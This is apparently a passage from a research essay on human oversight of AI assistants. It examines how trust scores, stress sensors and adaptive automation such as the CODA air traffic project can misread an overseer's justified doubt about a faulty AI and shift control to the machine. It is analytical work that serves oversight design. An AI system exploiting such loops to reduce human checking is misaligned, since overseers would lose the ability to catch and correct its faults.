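Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, used eye movements to distinguish disengagement from reduced vigilance, two states that are often confused in monitoring. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether its changes to the flight followed a rule. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that longer waits would make people disengage and that time on the task would reduce their vigilance.

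After long waits, the volunteers responded more slowly. While they waited, their eyes moved less and rested longer on each spot. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their gaze rested on each spot for less time. Long waits and time in the session therefore affected their eyes differently, which is some evidence against premise 2, the doubt about what instruments can tell apart. If a monitor can distinguish two kinds of inattention, it might learn to distinguish both from attention.

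However, the volunteers did not respond more slowly as the session went on, so the evidence that their vigilance had dropped comes from their eyes, not their performance. When the researchers used eye movements to predict whether a response would be slow or fast, they were right at most 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers did not measure anxiety.

Their results also suggest how a monitor could mistake a suspicious overseer for a disengaged one. A controller who stops scanning to study one doubtful forecast will probably move her eyes less and hold her gaze longer, as the volunteers did when they disengaged.

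### When anxiety fits the facts

Anxiety may contribute to good oversight as well as being confused with it. In *Effective Reaction to Danger*, Ein-Dor, Mikulincer and Shaver (2011) put each of 46 three-person groups in a room that slowly filled with harmless smoke from a computer. Groups noticed the smoke sooner if they included someone high in *attachment anxiety*, a tendency to worry that other people will not be there when needed.

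In *Scared Saviors* (2012), Ein-Dor and Tal made 80 people believe they had accidentally set off a computer virus. On the way to report it, each person met four distractions that could delay them. People with more attachment anxiety allowed fewer delays. The experiment tested how people raise the alarm about a danger they already believe exists, but overseers also have to notice the danger.

Neither result seems to have been independently replicated, and both concern a lasting worry about relationships rather than anxiety on a particular shift. Pooled data from clinical trials also cast doubt on the idea that anxious people are generally quicker to notice threats, because anxious patients paid no special attention to threatening material before treatment. Anxiety might help some overseers, but an organisation has no good reason to select people for it.

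In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion *fitting* if it represents its object accurately. Fear, for example, fits something dangerous. They argue that an emotion can be fitting even when it would be wrong or unhelpful to feel it. A controller might work better if she were less anxious, but that does not show that the assistant is safe.

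An emotion can also be the right kind but too strong or too weak. If a forecast has been slightly wrong twice, mild anxiety may be appropriate, but panic would not be.

Charlie Kurth applies this kind of analysis to anxiety in *The Anxious Mind* (2018). On his account, anxiety responds to uncertainty about a possible threat and can prompt people to be careful and look for more information. That is close to the definition of suspicion as uncertainty combined with a search, and it would explain why a justified doubt can feel unpleasant. But anxiety can also lead people to avoid a problem or keep going over it without learning anything.

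A person can have good reason to be anxious without having good reason to suspect the AI, because anxiety and suspicion may have different objects. An air traffic controller has good reason to be anxious when two aircraft are flying towards each other, even if her AI assistant has described them perfectly. If a supervisor asks only whether she has something to worry about, the answer will be yes whether the problem is the aircraft or the assistant, so the supervisor also has to ask whether the assistant is the problem.

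### Four overseers

Anxiety and vigilance can therefore vary separately. The table lists the signs one might expect from four hypothetical controllers who each receive the bad proposal from the original example, though nobody has measured these four cases side by side.

| Controller | Pulse | Behaviour | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and vigilant | normal | compares the forecast with the radar | catches the fault |
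| Anxious and vigilant | fast | compares them several times and answers late | catches the fault, with more false alarms |
| Anxious and inattentive | fast | looks at the panel without taking it in and answers late | misses the fault |
| Calm and complacent | normal | accepts within seconds | misses the fault |

A calm, vigilant controller has seen bad forecasts before. She measures the distance, rejects the proposal and carries on. A pulse monitor would record nothing unusual, but a log would show the delay and the rejection.

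A controller who had a near miss last month can be both anxious and vigilant. Her heart races as she checks the same distance three times. She may need a break or someone to talk to, but her evidence about the forecast is as good as a calm colleague's. If her supervisor treats her doubt as a symptom of anxiety, the fault will still be in the system after she goes home.

Monitoring can help most when a controller is anxious and inattentive. Perhaps her child is ill, and she has read the same line four times. She needs relief quickly and may not realise it. She could also be worried about the monitoring itself. The students in the inspection task had more intrusive thoughts about their own performance as they worked, and someone who knows that a supervisor can see her stress score may have even more.

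The calm, complacent controller has the best readings of the four, with a steady pulse and quick answers. A stress monitor would not flag her, although she needs help as much as the third controller does. An eye tracker might show that she never looked at the radar. Eye tracking could probably also have caught the distracted operator in the Uber crash.

Sorting these controllers by pulse would group each good overseer with a bad one. Adding response times would not separate the two anxious controllers, because both answer late. They differ in whether they compared the forecast with the radar and in what they found.

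### Tests that examine the doubt

An organisation could study the overseer's doubt itself instead of their body, for example by asking whether the doubt is about a particular output, such as a single forecast. Someone whose anxiety has another source may be uneasy about every proposal.

This test can fail in both directions. Anxious people can fixate on one detail that doesn't matter, and justified doubt can spread from one output to others. The controller in the original example went back over proposals she had already accepted because one bad forecast was a good reason to suspect others from the same software.

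A supervisor could also check whether the doubt eases when someone supplies evidence. Suspicion involves suspending judgement until more is known, so good evidence should help settle it. Anxiety about a sick child, for example, would not change when radar confirmed an AI's forecast.

The doubt should fall by the right amount, however, which may not be all the way to zero. Suppose the controller thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant has a fault, and a technician runs a check that would miss such a fault half the time. If the check finds nothing, the chance is

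(0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70) ≈ 18%

A controller who is still worried after being reassured is not being stubborn. If the reassurance comes from the assistant's own display, she may have reason to stay just as worried. People may also say they feel reassured to end the conversation, and a racing pulse takes time to settle even after the doubt has gone.

Over a longer period, an organisation could check whether the overseer can still tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Anxiety might make her readier to doubt without making her worse at telling them apart. Suppose the overseer in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs starts raising more doubts after a frightening incident. The table shows two ways this could happen.

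| Period | Faults caught | Sound outputs doubted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| After, if she only needs less evidence | 89% | 11% | 2.5 |
| After, if she tells them apart less well | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

The second row matches the best criterion in that example, so her extra suspicion is an improvement. In the third row, she doubts more but catches nothing more.

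But the difference is hard to measure when faults are rare. If the record contains 100 faults, chance could shift the estimate of d′ by about 0.3 in either direction. With ten faults, the shift could be about 0.9, which is more than the gap between the two possibilities. At a fault rate of 1%, it takes a record of about 1,000 outputs to get ten faults. Her d′ could also fall because the machine's faults had become harder to see.

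A lower criterion also doesn't show that anxiety is to blame. If an update has made the assistant less reliable, the overseer ought to need less evidence before doubting it. The organisation would have to check whether her doubts track real changes in the assistant, rising when it gets worse and falling after a repair. An anxious overseer could pass this test as easily as a calm one, because it doesn't measure how she feels.

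A doubt that fails this test may still be justified, because changes in reliability can be hard to notice. The seventeen Army aviators used their automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Suppose an assistant produces 200 outputs a day and its fault rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The average rises from two faults a day to four, but about one day in four will still have two or fewer, and the overseer may not notice all of those. She could take days to become more doubtful. She could also stay doubtful long after the fault is fixed if nobody tells her about the repair.

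## When checking the machine is scored as distrust

To find out whether an overseer's trust adjusts as a machine changes, an organisation would have to measure that trust while she works. A questionnaire after the shift could easily miss the ten minutes in which she stopped believing the machine. Researchers, many of them working with the military, are therefore trying to estimate trust from moment to moment, based on where people look, how their hearts beat and what they do with the machine's advice.

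The result is a trust score, which is relevant to premise 3, that the machine or the organisation treats a reading as a fault in the person. Unlike a fast pulse, which is not obviously anyone's fault, a low trust score can easily sound like a criticism.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers build a trust score much as they build a workload classifier, but with labels such as "high trust" and "low trust". The program can only learn the idea of trust that the researchers put into those labels.

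Some researchers label trust using people's own ratings. Others use behaviour, such as whether a person accepts the machine's advice. Still others infer it from how well the machine is working, assuming that people trust a good machine and distrust a bad one.

These methods can disagree about the same person. Suppose the air traffic controller reads the assistant's forecast, compares it with the radar and rejects it. If asked, she might say she still trusts the assistant with most flights. A label based on behaviour could be "low trust" because she checked the forecast or because she rejected it. A label based on the machine's performance would be "distrust" for the whole hour the assistant was faulty, including the minutes before she noticed.

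### Reading the advice first

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues asked 28 people to direct simulated drones searching for tornado survivors and bringing them supplies. Software suggested flight paths in batches of two to four. The suggestions were good for half of each 12-minute mission and poor for the other half, in alternating blocks, and nobody told the participants the quality would change. A poor path could take a drone outside the search area or through smoke.

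Participants could click on a suggestion to see the path before deciding. They could also accept or reject a whole batch unread. If they accepted it, the software picked one of the paths at random. The researchers took accepting unread as a sign of high trust, reading first as moderately low trust, and rejecting unread as very low trust.

By this standard, participants usually showed moderately low trust, since they read 81.1% of the 841 batches of suggestions before deciding. After reading, they accepted good suggestions about 2.7 times as often as poor ones. If good and poor suggestions came up equally often, about 73% of those they accepted after reading were good, compared with 50% for someone who accepted everything unread. Reading the suggestions therefore helped people use the software well, even though it counted as a sign of lower trust.

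The scheme is still a reasonable description of trust, since a person who trusted the software completely would have no need to look, and participants did accept more batches unread when they reported higher trust. Hartzler and colleagues left out decisions made after reading, which they regarded as judgements about the information and not signs of trust. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same experiment, dropped that distinction in its summary and described rejection in general as indicating very low trust. Under that wording, a participant who studied a path and rejected it because it led into smoke would get the lowest trust label.

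How often people check depends on more than trust. Hartzler and colleagues think their participants read so many suggestions because they had time to, and they recommend a heavier workload in future experiments so that checking takes time away from other work. That would make checking a better measure of trust in the laboratory. In a real control room, though, the same overseer would seem to trust the assistant less on a quiet shift than on a busy one. People are also more likely to reject advice when they are confident in their own ability, so an overseer who is confident because she is skilled could look distrustful.

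Checking did not clearly improve the missions. Participants' trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with their performance, and the order of good and poor advice did not affect the number of survivors they found. One reason may be that the software did not update its suggestions as the drones moved. If a participant took a while to decide, the drone first had to fly back to its earlier position.

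*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, by Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment in real aircraft, where mistakes have more serious consequences. Nine evaluation pilots each took part in live dogfights while an AI agent controlled their aircraft. They had to manage the mission and monitor the agent at the same time. The researchers measured trust by whether the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and validated these indicators against conventional ratings of trust.

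Disengaging the agent and cross-checking it are also part of a pilot's job if something goes wrong. Taking over just before the agent makes a dangerous turn suggests low trust, even though the pilot has acted at the right moment. Workload is ambiguous as well. A related thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, looks at how it varies with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks.

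Highland and colleagues leave it to future work to decide whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low, and they do not claim that low trust was a mistake. This is the right order, but it means that the live-flight study shows only that researchers can record signs of trust during flight, not that anyone can tell from those signs which pilots were watching the agent too closely.

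### When the machine supplies the label

The other way to avoid asking people about their trust is to change how accurate the machine is and assume that trust changes with it. Researchers at Purdue University did this in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018). They analysed data from 45 people who imagined driving a car with a sensor that reported either an obstacle or a clear road. After each report, participants pressed "trust" or "distrust" and learned whether they had been correct. The sensor was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

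The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and skin conductance at the fingers. They labelled all the data from the reliable block as trust and all the data from the faulty block as distrust. These labels were sensible on average, because a separate group of several hundred people online had pressed the buttons in roughly this pattern. But the labels did not reflect what each person wearing the electrodes thought. Someone who had not yet noticed that the sensor was faulty still counted as distrusting it.

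Models that used the same signals for everyone were right about 71% of the time, compared with about 79% for models that used signals chosen for each person. These figures may be too high because the researchers cut the recordings into one-second pieces that overlapped by half, then divided the pieces at random between training and testing. A test piece could therefore share half a second of recording with a training piece.

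Each person did the two blocks one after the other, so anything that changed slowly over the session, such as tiredness or the contact between an electrode and the scalp, could also have helped a model tell the blocks apart. The researchers varied the order of the blocks between people, but this would not remove the effect because they trained the models separately for each person.

Even if the accuracy is real, "distrust" is an odd name for what the models learned. In the faulty block, the sensor was no better than chance, so distrust was the correct response. A model that recognises this state could just as well help to detect faulty machines. The name matters because somebody who sees a reading of "distrust" may try to change the person's mind instead of repairing the machine.

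Akash and colleagues do lean towards changing the person's mind. Even the models fitted to individuals misclassified trust as distrust about 27% of the time. The researchers thought this would arguably do no harm because "the goal of the system would be to enhance trust". That may be true when the sensor is good, but if the system responded the same way during the faulty block, it would encourage people to believe a sensor that was right only about half the time.

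Machines can also differ in reputation. Lu's *Classifier + EEG* describes an experiment in which Choo and Nam (2022) varied both the reliability of an automated system and whether participants were told that "expert" or "novice" teams had written its algorithms. Choo and Nam then compared a program's estimates of trust, based on brain activity, with participants' own ratings. Varying both factors is a better way to study trust because people's beliefs about a machine can differ from its performance. A sensor could therefore measure a person's trust accurately even when that trust is based only on the reputation of the machine's makers.

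### What gaze and heartbeat add

When Gibbs and colleagues reanalysed the drone experiment, they used participants' own trust ratings, given from 1 to 5 about every half minute, as labels. They split each person's ratings at that person's median to label each moment as high or low trust. This allows for differences in how people use the scale, but it makes "low" purely relative. A participant whose ratings moved between 4 and 5 would still have moments labelled low trust. The researchers also dropped six people whose ratings did not vary enough, which left 22.

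When people reported low trust, they tended to look at more parts of the screen, which fits the idea that they were checking. Gibbs and colleagues then trained several models to predict trust from gaze. The best was right 76% of the time, and the researchers conclude that classifying trust from gaze is viable.

The rest of the results cast doubt on this. The best model found 100% of the low-trust moments, and when it predicted low trust it was right 76% of the time. These figures fit together only if it called almost every moment low trust. If 76 of every 100 moments are labeled low trust, a program that always predicts "low trust" will be right 76% of the time and find every low-trust moment without using the eye tracker. (A median would normally divide ratings more evenly, but many ratings on a five-point scale equal the median, and the researchers probably counted those as low.) The other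 models were less accurate overall, and a model meant to work on new people did not perform well.

An organisation that installed such a model would see its overseers classified as distrusting the machine nearly all the time. If it did not know that the model tends to give this result, it might well look for the cause in the overseers.

*Potential Indicators of Team Trust* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023), a US Army Research Laboratory study, compared about 300 measures of soldiers' bodies, speech and behaviour with their answers to questionnaires after simulated missions. The seven soldiers operated an armoured vehicle and two robotic ones with help from automated aids.

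When these soldiers trusted the technology more, their hearts tended to beat faster (a correlation of 0.37) and with less variation in the time between beats (−0.30), a pattern that usually goes with higher workload. Trust in human teammates was associated with more variation. A monitor based on this study would therefore score a faster heartbeat as a sign of trust in the machine, whereas Gibbs and colleagues suggest that a heavy mental load may indicate low trust.

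Pupil size also fluctuated more in soldiers who trusted the technology more, with a correlation of 0.60. Earlier studies had linked such fluctuations to fatigue and boredom, and the Army researchers think the soldiers may have been bored because the automation left them less to do. If so, an organisation that tried to raise this kind of trust score could end up with less alert overseers.

With so few people, these correlations may not hold elsewhere. The experiment was about technology and crew size and didn't vary how trustworthy the aids were. Crowell and colleagues say they can't tell whether changes in trust caused the changes in the soldiers' bodies. They also found no link between trust and how quickly crews responded to threats.

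In their results, soldiers' agreement with positive statements about the automation, such as that they could trust it, was unrelated to their agreement with negative ones, such as that they were suspicious of its outputs. Part of the reason may be that some people agree with most statements put to them. But people can also trust a machine and be suspicious of it at the same time, and a single score running from distrust to trust can't show both. The controller, for example, may rely on the assistant for routine traffic and still think that something is wrong with today's forecasts.

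### Low trust in bad advice

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that low trust can be accurate. The study's 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones on missions to destroy enemy air defences. Software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each suspected target, and a score above 80% counted as advice to attack. The software correctly distinguished real targets from decoys in some cases and was misleading in others. Participants could check the score by opening the data from individual drones. After each decision, they learned from a message whether they had been right.

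Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5 during the missions. The average was 3.82 in missions where the advice was good throughout or at the start, and 2.37 where it was bad throughout or at the start. The same people flew both kinds of mission, but the quality of the software's advice differed. A supervisor who saw only the ratings might have mistaken the lower scores for an attitude problem in some crews.

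However, trust did not keep up when the software changed partway through a mission. People went on distrusting software that had given bad advice at the start and then improved, and trusting software that had given good advice and then deteriorated. Hartzler and colleagues similarly found that participants accepted fewer good suggestions in missions that had begun with poor ones. This supports the case for measuring trust, because an overseer may have had an excellent reason for her doubts an hour ago but no longer have one, and she may need someone to tell her.

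The wristband participants wore was much less informative than their ratings. The simulator's metal shell interfered with its signal, and only the pilots' heart rates were usable. On a logarithmic scale, their heart rates were 0.03 below their usual level in the half minute before and after a message about a decision, and 0.01 below it at other times. The difference was statistically significant but only about 7% of a standard deviation. Someone who compared a reading from near a message with one from another time, and guessed that the lower one came from near the message, would be right about 52% of the time.

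This comparison is also weak evidence about distrust, because the analysis combined messages confirming that the software had been right with messages showing that it had been wrong. At most, it could show that pilots' hearts respond slightly to news, which fits the view of Ranes and colleagues that physiological measures of trust mostly track arousal.

Scielzo and Lin also report that people who trusted the drones more, according to a questionnaire after each mission, identified more targets correctly, with a correlation of 0.41. This correlation alone isn't a reason to raise people's trust, because it combines missions with good software and missions with bad software. Good software makes people more trusting and also helps them find the right targets, so trust and correct identifications would be correlated even if trust had no effect. Some invented results for four controllers show how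 misleading such a correlation can be.

| Controller | Assistant | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 5 | 80% |
| B | good | 3 | 80% |
| C | bad | 3 | 30% |
| D | bad | 1 | 50% |

Across all four controllers, the correlation between trust and correct decisions is 0.5. Yet trust makes no difference with the good assistant, and with the bad one the more suspicious controller does better. If a manager acted on the correlation and persuaded controller D to trust the assistant as much as C does, D might well make more mistakes. To learn whether trust helps, researchers would need to compare people who used equally good software.

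### How a score becomes an error

A low trust score doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake unless it is compared with how reliable the machine is. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a method for this comparison from Okamura and Yamada (2020). It uses three probabilities: how often the person thinks the machine will succeed at a task, how often it actually does, and how often the person would succeed without it.

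overtrust: believed reliability > person's own reliability > machine's actual reliability

undertrust: believed reliability < person's own reliability < machine's actual reliability

People overtrust a machine if they think it is better than they are when it is actually worse, and undertrust it if they think it is worse when it is actually better. This standard is fair because it counts both as errors and doesn't penalize anyone whose low opinion of a machine is correct. But the result depends on the figure used for the machine's actual reliability.

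Suppose a controller is right 90% of the time on her own and thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time. A colleague of equal ability thinks it is right 97% of the time, the figure in the developer's documentation. An update released after the documentation has reduced the assistant's true accuracy to 75%.

| | Judged by the documentation (97%) | Judged by actual reliability (75%) |
|---|---|---|
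| The controller, who believes 80% | undertrust | no error |
| Her colleague, who believes 97% | no error | overtrust |

When the system uses the old figure, it rates the controller poorly and her colleague well. Using the true figure reverses those ratings, though neither person has changed. Even a perfect trust sensor would not prevent this.

Outside the laboratory, someone has to estimate the true figure. Taylor's presentation describes a display meant to calibrate pilots' trust in software that flies dogfights. The technology, from the company SoarTech, was part of a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). The display shows the software's chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, based on a third party's assessment of its past performance in similar situations.

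Using a third party makes sense because a developer has an interest in a high figure and a faulty machine may assign high confidence to its own mistakes. But Taylor reports that the estimate was difficult to compute, that the project depended heavily on the software's developers for useful and reliable information, and that different developers' software did not produce equivalent data. The presentation suggests that the estimate should probably combine the software's own assessment with the third party's.

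The reliability figure also has to match the situation. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, by Lyons, Highland and colleagues, judgements of how appropriately an AI agent flew in live dogfights varied with the difficulty of the opponent. An average would hide such differences. Suppose an assistant's forecasts are correct 98% of the time in ordinary weather but only 70% of the time in storms, and one forecast in ten is for a storm. Its overall reliability is about 95%. A controller who is correct 85% of the time in storms is right to rely on her own judgement then, but a system that uses the overall figure will record this as undertrust.

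Even a fault rate that the organisation updates constantly can be slow to change. Suppose a developer tested an assistant on 5,000 outputs and found 50 faults, a rate of 1%. An update then raises the rate to 3%, so the next 1,000 outputs contain 30 faults. If overseers report all 30, the recorded rate rises only to 80 in 6,000, or 1.3%, which is less than half the current rate. If they report only ten, the recorded rate is 60 in 6,000, which is still 1%.

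Overseers who expect a worse score for doubting the assistant may report fewer faults. The assistant's recorded reliability would then stay high, and overseers who still doubted it would look even more mistaken.

These definitions are also hard to apply to oversight because they suit a pilot who must decide whether to fly the aircraft or let the software do it, whereas an overseer can combine the machine's work with her own judgement. If an assistant is right 99% of the time and a controller working alone would be right 95% of the time, she shouldn't replace its proposals with her own. But if she can catch 80% of its faults by checking, only 0.2% of its outputs will get past her with a fault. Whether checking is worth the time and the false alarms depends on how much damage a fault would do, not on whether she is more accurate than the assistant. A log full of checks therefore doesn't prove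 that she underrates it.

### Whether the aim is calibrated trust

Researchers in this field recognize that high trust is not always good, and their stated aim is usually calibrated trust. Scielzo and Lin want cockpit displays to change how much information pilots see in response to overtrust as well as distrust. Crowell and colleagues want to intervene when trust is too low or too high. Taylor says a system must sometimes prompt its user to trust it less, and acknowledges that this is counterintuitive.

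Some of this work has had good results. Taylor recounts that Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of cue about the quality of a machine's work, and that all four improved trust calibration compared with no cue. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that people calibrated their trust better when a display showed the system's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. Methods like these give overseers more information without penalising anyone, and they could help a suspicious controller if the information is right.

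The studies of trust sensors fit the aim less well. Akash and colleagues write about enhancing trust. Gibbs and colleagues also mention calibration, but they say its purpose is to regain the operator's confidence, and they treat low trust as the most important state to detect. Their experiment included plenty of poor advice, so they could have checked whether the advice was poor each time trust was rated low, but their model predicts only whether trust was low. The researchers in the live-flight study were more cautious and left the question open.

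So the evidence for premise 3 is mixed. Nobody in these experiments punished a participant for distrusting a machine, and most of the researchers would object to doing so. But a sensor that detects only low trust can't be used to calibrate trust without a good estimate of the machine's reliability, which was hard to obtain in Taylor's project. Without that estimate, a designer who wants the system to act on the score is likely to treat low trust itself as the problem.

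*Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a study of fighter pilots using route-finding software, was part of an effort to help the French Air Force evaluate such tools. It analysed cases of overtrust and undertrust and used them to draw up design principles for the software. In this approach, a pilot's reluctance to accept a route is a reason to examine the tool.

Letting people check a system can also build trust. Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied test pilots working with a system that steers aircraft away from the ground, and found that chances to verify its reliability were among the things that shaped the pilots' trust in it. A score taken in the first week would have been taken while such pilots were checking the system. If the system was reliable, those checks would have given them a reason to trust it later, and a designer who discouraged checking to improve the first week's scores would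 have removed that reason.

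## When a strain reading gives the machine more to do

Trust scores mostly affect overseers slowly, through designers and managers who decide what to do about them. Adaptive automation can react within seconds. When it estimates that the overseer is under high strain, it takes on more of the work, but she may be under strain because she is checking that machine. This would fit Premise 4, that the response to a reading reduces the overseer's influence or standing, because she would lose control over part of her work.

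### How doubt could lead to more automation

Suppose the air traffic controller handles ten flights herself and supervises an AI assistant that handles four. Each of her own flights takes 5 units of her attention, and each of the assistant's takes 1 while she trusts the assistant, so she uses 54 of her 100 available units.

Then she finds a mistake in one of the assistant's forecasts. She has to work out what the assistant is planning for each of its flights and compare the plan with the radar, which takes 7 units per flight. Her total rises to 78. The monitor registers high strain, and the assistant takes two more flights. That leaves her with eight flights of her own and six to check, or 82 units. Because her reading has gone up, the system may move another two.

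| Flights she handles | Flights the assistant handles | Load if she trusts it (1 unit each) | Load if she checks lightly (3 units each) | Load if she checks thoroughly (7 units each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 54 | 62 | 78 |
| 8 | 6 | 46 | 58 | 82 |
| 6 | 8 | 38 | 54 | 86 |

The numbers are invented, but the condition applies generally. Moving a flight to the assistant lowers the controller's load if supervising that flight takes less attention than handling it, and raises her load if supervising takes more. The same transfer can therefore reduce the load on a controller who trusts the assistant and increase it for one who has found a fault in it.

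The loop stops when the system reaches its limit or she gives up checking. If she gives up in the last row, her load drops from 86 to 38, which would look like a success in a log of strain readings.

### CODA's modes and indices

CODA, the European project to build an adaptive assistant for air traffic controllers, shows how such a loop could arise in practice. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, give the assistant three modes:

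- In *Manual*, it monitors and informs, and the controller keeps all the tasks.
- In *Proactive-Light*, it recommends taking over certain tasks and waits for her approval.
- In *Proactive-Strong*, it starts taking over those tasks, notifies her and gives her a short time to veto.

Three indices determine the mode. The traffic index reflects things like the number of aircraft and whether their paths converge. The task index uses logged events, such as calls to neighbouring sectors and tasks still waiting. The mental-state index comes from sensors and behaviour, and covers workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance. Each index is low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and in a short-term prediction, and the system takes a weighted average of the two. It then acts on the highest index:

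S = max(traffic, task load, mental state)

If S stays above one threshold for long enough, the assistant moves from Manual to Proactive-Light. A higher threshold moves it to Proactive-Strong. Different thresholds for moving back down keep the assistant from flipping between modes.

Suppose traffic is light and few tasks are waiting, so both of those indices are 1. The controller has found a bad forecast and is checking the others. Her mental-state index is 3, now and in the prediction. Veyrié and colleagues do not give threshold values, so assume they are 2 and 2.5.

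S = max(1, 1, 3) = 3

That score is above both thresholds. If it stays there and the system's confidence in its estimate of her state is high enough, the assistant will move up to Proactive-Strong, although neither the traffic nor the tasks justify it.

A table in the same paper gives mental state a smaller role. There, a high value can support more automation when traffic or task load also indicates demand, but it cannot authorise unsafe delegation by itself. By that description, the assistant should stay in Manual in this example. The paper does not reconcile the table with the threshold rule, which it labels as the implemented policy.

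The stricter version would be safer, but the controller's doubt might still meet its conditions. While she checks the forecasts, she phones the neighbouring sector and leaves routine tasks waiting. Both the call and the waiting tasks count towards the task index, so her checking could raise it to 2 or 3.

The prediction could work in her favour by lowering the index. Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026) describe the model behind it in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States*, and have only partly validated it. The model calculates how upcoming tasks will affect a controller, based on the tasks' complexity, her time on task and sources of stress. Doubt about the assistant is not an upcoming task, so the model may well predict a mental-state index of 1 while her current one is 3. If the two are weighted equally, the combined index would be 2, enough for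 Proactive-Light but not for Proactive-Strong. The current reading would need at least three-quarters of the weight to bring the combined index to 2.5.

The rule has no information about whether the assistant is working properly. It uses three indices with three levels each, both for the present and for the near future, which makes 729 possible combinations, and none of them describes a faulty assistant. The researchers also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and controllers about when automation should increase, decrease or stay the same. Each judgement was about a combination of traffic, task load and mental state, so the judgements could not show what people would want when the assistant was faulty.

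### CODA's safeguards

CODA limits what the assistant may take over. It can handle routine support tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code or preparing a handover to the next sector, but keeping aircraft apart remains the controller's job. The assistant in the original example, which proposed a climb through another aircraft's altitude, would break this rule. CODA also does not act on any flight involved in a detected or suspected conflict.

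These limits rule out the most dangerous version of the loop, as long as a person or a system detects the conflict. But suppose CODA uses the same faulty forecast that the controller is checking. The forecast shows the two aircraft well apart, so CODA detects no conflict and may keep treating both flights as eligible for takeover. The traffic index may stay low for the same reason. The controller would have to tell the system about her suspicion or keep the flights herself.

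She can do that with a veto or, in Proactive-Strong, by taking a task back before the assistant starts carrying it out. The first design gave her five seconds to veto. Two experienced controllers who reviewed the final prototype said this was "much too short" and that 10 or 15 seconds would be better. A longer window helps, but every veto still interrupts whatever she is checking.

As another safeguard, when the system is not confident enough in its estimate of her mental state, it ignores the estimate and goes no further than Proactive-Light. This protects her from bad data but not from a correct reading that the system attributes to the wrong cause. It also means that a controller who wore no sensors might never have a task taken without her approval, because the strongest mode requires a reliable mental-state estimate.

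Veyrié and colleagues describe the mental-state index as a sign of how much support a person needs, not a "fitness-for-duty label". They also give examples of when a controller should reject a task transfer or take a task back, such as when she expects two aircraft to come close but there is no formal conflict yet. This is good evidence against premise 3, the claim that a reading counts as a fault in the person. At least on paper, CODA treats refusal as part of the job. However, controllers in the workshops also suggested alerting the supervisor when a controller is overloaded or fatigued, and a supervisor might interpret that alert less generously.

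The display shows whether traffic, tasks or mental state is driving a change of mode, and the system can log the cause. An organisation could check these logs for the loop. The entries most likely to show it would be those where mental state alone triggered more automation soon after a controller had rejected one of the assistant's proposals.

### Four controllers in Madrid

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports the results of a five-day test of a CODA prototype in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers used the prototype in a realistic simulation, with people playing the pilots over the radio. For technical reasons, the prototype moved whole flights between the controller and the AI instead of single tasks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, the AI received selected flights automatically, and the controller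 could take them back.

Stress and fatigue fell, and vigilance and situation awareness improved. The system also reduced conflicts between aircraft during peak traffic. These benefits count against the idea that handing flights to a machine must lead to ever more strain and automation.

Mental workload, however, did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time it took to learn the system and partly to the need to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. A notice from CODA, by contrast, lists workload among the improvements. The notice covers an earlier workshop and a small-scale simulation as well as the final trial, which may explain the difference.

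With only four participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in workload. Still, the explanation fits the earlier table. The controllers saved effort on the flights they handed over but used some of it to watch those flights. The three test scenarios varied the amount of traffic and were not designed around a faulty AI. A controller who had found a mistake would probably watch more closely and might end up with more work than she started with. But controllers who had used a reliable system for months might need to watch it less, and their workload could fall.

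The trial does not show which of these would happen. To find out, researchers would have to plant faults in the assistant, give only some controllers extra automation when their strain rose, and compare how many faults each group caught.

### A submarine that estimates its crew's workload

One way to break the loop is to estimate workload without measuring the person. Conklin and colleagues propose this for submarine sailors who review an AI system's reasoning about possible cyberattacks. Their estimate is based on the boat's situation and applies to the whole control room rather than to one sailor. It leaves out manual overrides, so repeatedly overruling the AI does not raise it.

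The rest of the loop remains, because a high strain estimate reduces how much of the AI's reasoning a person sees. For each alert, the system chooses whether to handle it alone and log it, show the sailor the riskiest step, show the full reasoning, or pass the case to experts on shore.

Conklin and colleagues anticipate the danger that the display will hide alerts just when an attack would do the most harm. Their system separately estimates the boat's exposure to attack, which rises when its external communications are active. When exposure is high, the system shows more alerts, whatever the workload. High workload alone makes it hide only the alerts it rates as low in value.

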